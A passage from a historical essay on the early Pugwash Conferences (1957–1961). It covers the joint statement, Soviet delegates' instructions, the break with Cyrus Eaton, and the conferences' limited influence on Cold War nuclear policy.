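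Bohr had asked what new information a declaration could contain. The likely effects of nuclear war were familiar by 1957, but scientists from both blocs now accepted an estimate of the harm from nuclear tests, which was a fair answer to his question.

### Control of weapons

Pauli's doubt that physicists would agree once they moved on to politics applied to the second committee. Its report fits on one page. The committee wrote that war itself had to end and that limiting weapons was not enough. It called for less tension between nations, an end to the arms race, and reasonable safeguards that would be improved step by step. It also admitted that nuclear arsenals had grown so large that a completely reliable system of control no longer seemed possible. Its one specific proposal was a prompt suspension of bomb tests, which it said "could be a good first step".

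Neither the admission nor the proposal appears in the main text of the joint statement or in the four points as Rotblat quoted them in 1998.

In the main text the scientists explained instead why agreements were hard to reach. When two powers are delicately balanced, even minor questions acquire strategic importance, because any solution seems to favour one side. The scientists thought it unrealistic to wait for trust to grow suddenly. It was more likely to grow from "small beginnings", so even small agreements in limited fields could matter a great deal. This approach was more gradual than that of the manifesto, which also treated a ban on nuclear weapons as a first step but said little about the steps in between. But if every minor question looks strategic, small agreements will be hard to reach as well, and the scientists did not suggest which ones might avoid this problem.

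They were more definite about how a nuclear war might start. The greatest danger, they thought, was a war between two smaller nations in which the United States and the Soviet Union intervened on opposite sides and used atomic weapons on the battlefield. They believed it would be very difficult to keep such a war limited, and called for political settlements to prevent local wars. Szilard probably had a large part in this passage. On 7 July he had proposed that the conference discuss whether fighting local wars with atomic weapons could avert a general catastrophe, and later that month he described the same danger in almost the same terms.

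The scientists said nothing about the main dispute between the governments. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and the United States would not accept a ban on nuclear weapons without safeguards (Lüscher, *Party, Peers, Publicity*, in Kraft and Sachse, 2020). The scientists' joint statement called for "adequate" control but did not demand inspectors or a ban. It also omitted three topics from Szilard's list of 7 July: American air bases in the Middle East, the division of Germany, and the Soviet Union's reasons for rejecting the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

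The omissions were deliberate. The scientists wrote that they had tried not to aggravate differences between nations by stressing "technical considerations unwelcome to one or other" of the great powers. This complicates Rotblat's explanation of their success and means that Pauli was at least half right. Scientific habits may well have helped them agree about strontium-90, where they had measurements to compare, but they agreed on control partly by leaving things out, including technical points that some of them presumably thought true.

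### The two who did not sign

The Pugwash Conference press release describes the statement as "unanimously adopted by the scientists whose names are below". Two scientists abstained, so this description is accurate only because the list omits their names.

Rotblat wrote that Szilard habitually abstained from public statements he had helped to formulate. Anne Eaton said he refused to agree with a majority on anything, even his own proposal. Szilard wrote in a letter of 20 August 1957 that he abstained because the statement advocated an end to bomb tests in a way that was "somewhat misleading, even though very meek". He did not explain what was misleading about it.

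Szilard's own account deserves more weight, since he wrote it within six weeks and was describing his own motive. He was open to some kinds of public statement. His proposal of 7 July was a draft for the press, in which the scientists would list the questions they had examined and say why they mattered, without claiming to have agreed on the answers. The others preferred a consensus statement, and he complained on 22 July that drafting it had taken up most of the meeting.

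Less is known about Foster, who gave the control committee a paper on bomb tests. According to Rotblat he abstained "largely for personal reasons".

### Eleven beliefs

The third committee declared that, outside their professional work, scientists had a paramount duty to do everything they could to prevent war. They were to inform the public and, when they had the opportunity, help shape national policy. The committee listed eleven beliefs that scientists shared, to show that those from any political system could accept this duty. Anne Eaton reported that the list was based on Rabinowitch's paper.

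Several of the eleven points are general remarks about the benefits of science and the folly of war, but some would have been uncomfortable reading in Moscow. The eighth describes the need for cooperation as permanent, not a matter of temporary "coexistence" between different systems. The Soviet government called its foreign policy "peaceful coexistence". According to the eleventh, science develops best when free from any dogma imposed from outside and able to question all postulates, including its own. Kuzin, Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and Zhou all signed, although Kuzin worked in a field where, as Anne Eaton had heard, genes had to obey the rules of dialectical materialism.

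### Whether the delegates represented only themselves

In a letter to her father, Anne Eaton wrote that "no one represents anything but himself", but she also mentioned that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had chosen the Soviet participants.

Topchiev was the academy's secretary general and a member of the Communist Party. Skobeltsyn did not belong to the party, but he had advised the Soviet side on the control of nuclear weapons at the United Nations atomic energy talks from 1946 to 1948. Lüscher, who worked in the records of the Soviet Pugwash group, found that the party decided soon after the manifesto that some Soviet scientists should take part in the contacts growing out of it. In the later 1950s, the academy's governing body usually issued directives before the conferences, instructing participants to push the party line and support Khrushchev's foreign policy. This does not prove that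 it issued one for July 1957, but the academy had picked the delegation and sent Topchiev, one of its own officers, to lead it, so he would have known what it expected even without a directive.

Pavlichenko came as an interpreter. Rotblat shared a car with him and Topchiev on the way to Pugwash, and concluded within half an hour that Pavlichenko also had a second assignment. At the first session Topchiev, who spoke no English, made an important statement in Russian. Pavlichenko added a good deal of party propaganda to his translation. Rabinowitch, a native of St Petersburg, told him bluntly that this was not quite what Topchiev had said, and gave a correct translation. Pavlichenko was much more careful after that.

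Rotblat told this story forty years later. Anne Eaton does not mention it in her letter, where she describes Pavlichenko only as a plump, smiling young man who showed people photographs of his family. If Rotblat remembered correctly, the episode is evidence of political supervision, but it also suggests that Topchiev was not simply reciting the party line, since his interpreter would then have had little to add.

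This fits Lüscher's general view that the Soviet participants managed to combine at least two loyalties, to the state and to their foreign colleagues. In their reports to Moscow they used the party's vocabulary to emphasise the points on which Pugwash and the party agreed. The agreement was real, since Moscow was also campaigning for disarmament and an end to tests. The Soviet scientists could therefore sign most of the statement both sincerely and obediently, and it is impossible to tell from the text alone whether they signed out of conviction, obedience or both. The eleventh belief is the best evidence of their independence, though the Soviet government may have been willing to tolerate a sentence about free inquiry in an appendix to a foreign press release.

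The Chinese case is similar. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (Barrett 2022) shows that Chinese policymakers expected scientists to act as agents of the state abroad. Officials debated the manifesto internally as early as 1955 and could often shape what followed. But scientists had some freedom overseas, because they conducted the conversations themselves and reported on them afterwards.

Zhou disagreed with Szilard, who wanted to make the nuclear stalemate stable. Zhou considered a stable stalemate inconceivable, because new weapons would upset it and any country willing to spend the resources could have the bomb. When Rotblat asked him directly, he said that China did not have it "yet". China tested one in 1964. Zhou may have been giving his own opinion or Beijing's, but his forecast was franker than anything in the joint statement.

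Nothing comparable is known about the American participants in 1957. Victor Weisskopf, one of the seven, wrote in his memoirs that western scientists at Pugwash were free to give their personal views, while the Soviet delegates always represented their government. Lüscher thinks this understates how mixed the Soviets' motives were, but the difference was real, and Russell's description of scientists who "represent nobody" did not fit every participant. Weisskopf did not see this as a defect. He valued the meetings because the Soviet delegates, who were close to the centres of power in Moscow, gave him access to the people who made Soviet policy.

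## From one meeting to a series, and the break with Eaton

Russell and Rotblat had organised one meeting, but to hold more they needed a body that could choose a place, raise money and send invitations. In December 1957 Russell, Rotblat, Powell, Rabinowitch and Skobeltsyn became the first members of the Continuing Committee, which Russell chaired. Meeting in London that month, they agreed on three aims: to influence governments, to give scientists a channel of communication, and to educate the public.

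These aims were hard to pursue together, since people who advise governments speak most freely when nobody will publish what they say. The committee therefore planned two kinds of conference. Small private meetings would discuss the points on which official disarmament talks kept breaking down, and would end without a public statement. Larger public meetings would deal with the social effects of science and end with a declaration and a press conference. Russell's invitation to the first conference had offered both privacy and a public statement at a single meeting.

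The committee never created a formal membership. Kraft and Sachse explain in the introduction to their book that anyone who had attended a conference counted as a "Pugwashite" but had no right to attend the next. The committee drew up each guest list, often from personal recommendations. In September 1958 it grew to nine members, three each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. By 1960 the Americans were Rabinowitch, the geneticist Bentley Glass and the nuclear chemist Harrison Brown, while Topchiev had joined Skobeltsyn on the Soviet side. National groups formed in other countries and sent the committee annual reports and money, but they did not control the invitations. The committee could drop a participant by not inviting him again, though this proved harder with Eaton because he had paid the bills.

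### Lac Beauport to Moscow

The second conference was held privately from 31 March to 11 April 1958 at Lac Beauport, a ski resort near Quebec. The official disarmament talks in London had recently collapsed, and the scientists met to discuss the dangers of the situation and ways of reducing them. Eaton paid for everything. His assistant, Betty Royon, and the British radiobiologist Patricia Lindop worked at night to have each day's proceedings ready by morning, and processed nearly a thousand pages. The committee sent the proceedings to heads of government but did not publish them.

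The Soviet group came with twelve pages of instructions, which Lüscher describes in his chapter in Kraft and Sachse. The group was to press for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to tests, and to remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous October. They also took home Szilard's suggestion that ten or fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. In June Topchiev put this to Khrushchev, with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme. The party leadership approved the plan within weeks, although the talks did not take place that year.

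The third conference, from 14 to 20 September 1958, was the first public one. It began in Kitzbühel, in the Austrian Alps, and ended in Vienna. Hans Thirring, an Austrian physicist who had been at Pugwash in 1957 and sat in the upper house of parliament for the Socialists, won the government's support. Austria had declared itself neutral in 1955 and wanted to be a meeting place for East and West. At the opening Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev, which some western scientists took as proof that the Soviet participants merely repeated their government's position. In Vienna an audience of 10,000 heard the scientists' statement of aims, the Vienna Declaration. Soviet and Chinese newspapers covered it at length, but it attracted little attention in the West. Ten days later the Soviet Union resumed the nuclear tests it had suspended in March.

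All three nuclear powers had stopped testing by the summer of 1959, when a smaller group met privately at Baden, near Vienna. The scientists hoped to revive the stalled Geneva negotiations on a permanent test ban, but the American and Soviet participants blamed each other for the deadlock. Rotblat thought the meeting was less effective than the earlier ones, probably because it was badly organised without Eaton's money and staff. Another reason may be that the Soviet Academy had instructed its delegates to insist on an immediate end to all tests and to dismiss western doubts about the control of underground and high-altitude explosions.

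Journalists pestered the participants at Baden for interviews, and the organisers coined the motto "Private but not secret". The proceedings would go to earlier participants and heads of government but not to the press.

The committee was so short of money that it returned to Pugwash in August 1959 for the fifth conference, which widened the scientists' subject beyond nuclear weapons to biological and chemical ones. Eaton and his wife took care of everything, and Royon's staff ran the office again. The conference's smooth running after the muddle at Baden showed how much the scientists still relied on Eaton.

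Soviet scientists offered to host the sixth conference in Moscow because the first five had all taken place in the West. The committee planned it for April 1960 but moved it to September because it could not find enough Americans with government connections to match the Soviet group. Several Americans who had accepted then withdrew during the presidential election campaign. Jerome Wiesner, an electronics specialist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained to a frustrated Topchiev that they feared attacks at home. The conference opened at the end of November, after John F. Kennedy's victory. It was private, and most participants from both sides thought it a great success. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow, who both attended, soon joined the new administration.

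### Why trust came before disarmament

The Vienna Declaration has seven parts. The first four deal with the need to end war, the conditions for ending the arms race, the consequences of a world war and the hazards of bomb tests. The other three concern international cooperation in science, the peaceful uses of technology and the responsibilities of scientists. The text went through several drafts, and Rabinowitch and Rotblat were closely involved in writing it.

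The scientists called for an end to war and the arms race, but they did not demand immediate disarmament. They argued that nations could reduce their arms only in a climate of mutual trust, which they admitted did not exist. The control committee had conceded in 1957 that completely reliable control no longer seemed possible. If inspectors cannot find every hidden bomb, a government that gives up its own bombs has to trust that other governments are not hiding theirs.

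The scientists believed they could help supply it, because scientists with different allegiances "easily find a common basis of understanding". There was also a political advantage in not beginning the declaration with a call for complete disarmament. Many Americans regarded such calls as Soviet propaganda, and beginning with one would have put off the advisers the committee most wanted to attract.

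The arms race was itself a major cause of the distrust, so governments could wait for ever if each needed to trust the other before it disarmed. Scientists could not simply pass on their trust in one another to their governments, and the quarrels at Baden showed that they did not always trust one another. Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could set aside national loyalties a myth, but say it brought people to the conferences and helped to keep them there in bad times.

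Topchiev told the Soviet Academy that the declaration had caused much disagreement and that the Soviet view had prevailed. The second claim is hard to believe, because the declaration postponed disarmament, one of Moscow's main demands. He was reporting to the body that had given him his instructions, so he had good reason to describe a compromise as a victory.

### What Eaton paid for

Eaton paid in full for the first, second and fifth conferences, the three held in Canada, as the American members of the committee wrote in 1960. Some accounts wrongly credit him with financing the first three. For the third, according to Sachse, the Austrians provided public funding, but the Americans had to raise their own travel costs. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, of which $10,000 came from Eaton. He also paid for the conference office in Kitzbühel. He gave nothing towards the Baden conference, and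 Soviet scientists hosted the one in Moscow.

These sums do not include the work of his staff in Cleveland, who compiled the proceedings after each conference. The staff also sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists worldwide, asking what the conferences should become. Only 20 per cent of the western scientists replied, and most of those preferred small meetings on specific problems. In the Soviet Union, where the academy organised the survey, 83 per cent replied, and the overwhelming majority wanted large public conferences. The Soviet government wanted these too, though the scientists may have been sincere.

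Rotblat then asked British scientists why so few had answered the first questionnaire. This time he enclosed a stamped envelope, and 90 per cent replied. He reported that 48 per cent favoured the conferences and 27 per cent opposed them. Another 1.5 per cent had ignored the first questionnaire because they disliked the name Pugwash.

### Eaton's campaign and Rabinowitch's case for restraint

Eaton saw the scientists' conferences as part of the same programme as his seminars, and he wanted philosophers, historians and businessmen to join the scientists. He thought the first conference had proved that people from hostile countries could talk, reach an understanding and part as friends, and that statesmen should do the same. He told American television viewers in May 1958 that communism was "here to stay" and so was capitalism. He believed that the more the Russians saw of American homes, food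 and cars, the more they would want them and the less interest they would take in war.

In the same interview he compared the surveillance of Americans by the FBI and other agencies to the work of the Gestapo. The chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated alleged communists, announced that he would summon Eaton to testify, but he never did. Most newspapers took Eaton's side. The following January Eaton published a twelve-point programme in *The Nation*. He wanted the president to dismiss the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, recognise communist China and sign a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union.

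Rabinowitch had been complaining about Eaton's "drum beating" since November 1957. He explained his reasons most clearly in a letter to Rotblat in May 1959, which Sachse quotes. If the scientists only wanted to rouse their colleagues and the public, he wrote, they could ignore suspicions about their respectability. But they also wanted to carry messages between governments, and for that "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable". Rabinowitch thought this second task was much more important. He wanted to recruit military strategists and government advisers, and believed that the private meetings could do without Powell, Pauling or even Harrison Brown.

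The two approaches came into conflict that September, when Khrushchev called for universal disarmament at the United Nations. Eaton telegraphed the committee to suggest that it endorse the proposal at once. Rabinowitch replied that the conferences could bring all scientists together only if they avoided statements that seemed to favour one side. He wrote to Russell that such a declaration would win brief publicity but use up influence that might matter much more in the long run.

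Rabinowitch's argument was consistent, but Eaton could fairly have objected that a group that needs the confidence of governments must be careful about criticising them, whereas the manifesto had bypassed governments and appealed to the public. Eaton's weakness was that he spoke as if the scientists agreed with him. They had not asked him to speak for them, and his statements put some of their reputations at risk at home.

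### The break

In May 1960 Russell's wife, Edith, found that the introduction to the proceedings of the Baden conference, which Eaton's office had prepared, described Eaton as the founder of the movement. Baden was the only conference so far to which he had contributed no money. She demanded that Rotblat send every participant a correction.

Other troubles came at the same time. The Ford Foundation had recently refused to support the committee and its planned conference in India. The foundation considered the conferences too political, and there was an impression that Eaton was already paying for them. On 3 May the Soviet news agency reported that Eaton had won the Lenin Peace Prize. Two weeks later a summit of the four great powers in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. Khrushchev, who had publicly insulted President Eisenhower, delayed his departure from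 Paris to chat with the Eatons for twenty minutes in front of the press.

The Continuing Committee discussed Eaton at length in London in June. Russell said that Eaton was interested only in himself, "not Pugwash". But Powell wanted to avoid a formal break, because Eaton had influence with newspapers and officials and could do more damage as an enemy. The Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating. Topchiev said that without Eaton there would have been no meetings, and that a competent press officer could correct any wrong impressions. Skobeltsyn added that the scientists also distorted the truth when they presented the conferences as purely scientific gatherings, since a lawyer, for example, had attended the first one.

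Skobeltsyn had a point, but he was not neutral. On 1 July he spoke at the ceremony in Pugwash where Eaton received his prize before about 5,000 people. In his acceptance speech Eaton mentioned more than twenty conferences "held under the Pugwash name", counting his own seminars along with the scientists' five.

The committee agreed to replace Royon, to write a "true history" of the conferences and to stay on good terms with Eaton. The Americans abandoned this last policy in September. On the 13th a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists to the United States. The report came in the middle of the election campaign, and Wiesner had just told the committee in London that, after two years of effort, the American government might be about to support the conferences.

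Brown, Glass and Rabinowitch answered in a letter that appeared in several newspapers and in Rabinowitch's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They acknowledged Eaton's funding but denied that he had initiated the conferences or influenced their content. In future he could attend only as a guest and could not sponsor a meeting. They also corrected his explanation for the choice of Moscow, pointing out that nobody had yet looked into holding a conference in the United States. Royon later attributed the letter to the "petty jealousies of some men of science".

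The Soviet members went along with this. They wanted to reach the decision-makers in Washington and had come to see that Eaton was an obstacle. Eaton travelled to Moscow in November, but under a rule that nobody could issue publicity without consulting the committee. The rule worked because the state controlled the press there. The Americans also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, but Topchiev warned them not to raise the matter in Moscow, and the conferences kept the name.

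### The official history

Rotblat published the promised history in 1962. He traced the conferences from the atomic scientists' organisations of the 1940s, through the hydrogen bomb and the manifesto, to July 1957. He described Eaton as one of several possible donors, and wrote that Eaton offered to pay anonymously and promised to leave the scientists alone.

A historian who has since worked in Eaton's papers in Cleveland argues that this version understated his part. Eaton's earlier seminars already had the closed sessions and relaxed setting that participants and historians have often credited for the first conference's success. He also had his own ideas about how to bridge the Cold War divide, and he financed the scientists because of them. In this historian's view, the scientists worked out the purpose of their conferences partly by arguing with Eaton, then left those arguments out of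 their accounts.

The criticism is right about the setting. Russell recalled that he accepted Eaton's offer partly because Eaton had experience with similar conferences. But this does not make Eaton the founder, since others had called for the conference and drawn up its agenda before they accepted his hospitality. The official history also left out people with a better claim than Eaton's, including Burhop, who was still missing from the count of participants.

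### The Senate report of May 1961

Eaton's enemies still attacked the scientists after the break. In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, published an analysis in which its staff described the conferences as instruments of Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes. They wrote that Communist scientists arrived as captives of "an inflexible political dogma" and that scientists from the free world had been unable to compete with them. They devoted twelve pages to Eaton and also attacked Russell.

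This was partly true, because the Soviet delegates did receive political instructions, and in more detail than Dodd could have known. But his staff's evidence was weak. As Paul Rubinson points out in his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, they relied on favourable articles in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, and praise from a communist newspaper does not prove that communists controlled a conference.

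The claim that the Americans were no match for the Soviets is even weaker. The Vienna Declaration put trust before disarmament, against the Soviet government's wishes. In 1960 the Soviet hosts postponed their own conference twice to suit the Americans, kept it private and helped to silence Eaton, the American they liked best. The committee's American members had publicly disowned Eaton eight months before the analysis appeared. Rubinson finds that the analysis had no immediate effect on the American group, and Wiesner was by then Kennedy's science adviser.

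### Whether any government listened

The conferences' clearest influence was on a small matter. After Szilard talked with Soviet scientists at Lac Beauport, the authorities allowed the mother and sister of Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the American hydrogen bomb, to leave Hungary. Khrushchev also approved Szilard's plan for private talks, which shows that ideas from the conferences could reach the Soviet leadership quickly. Neither decision changed Soviet policy on weapons.

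At first the scientists had access in Washington but little effect. After the Lac Beauport meeting, Wiesner reported to Eisenhower's science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. But in March 1960 Rabinowitch tried to win over George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, who replied that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". Rubinson calls the scientists' influence in these years "intermittent and sporadic".

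The British and American governments took more interest in the Moscow conference. British officials had regarded the meetings as a communist front, but they now asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a strong and politically reliable team. After the conference, Wiesner reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. He wrote in 1987 that the Soviet scientists he had met at Pugwash conferences were very important to his efforts to achieve one. His account is good evidence that an adviser to the president found the conferences useful, but it does not show that they had changed any government's decision on nuclear weapons by 1961.

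The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing shortly before the scientists met in Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961, for their first conferences in the United States. Two years later, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow while their country was preparing the tests.
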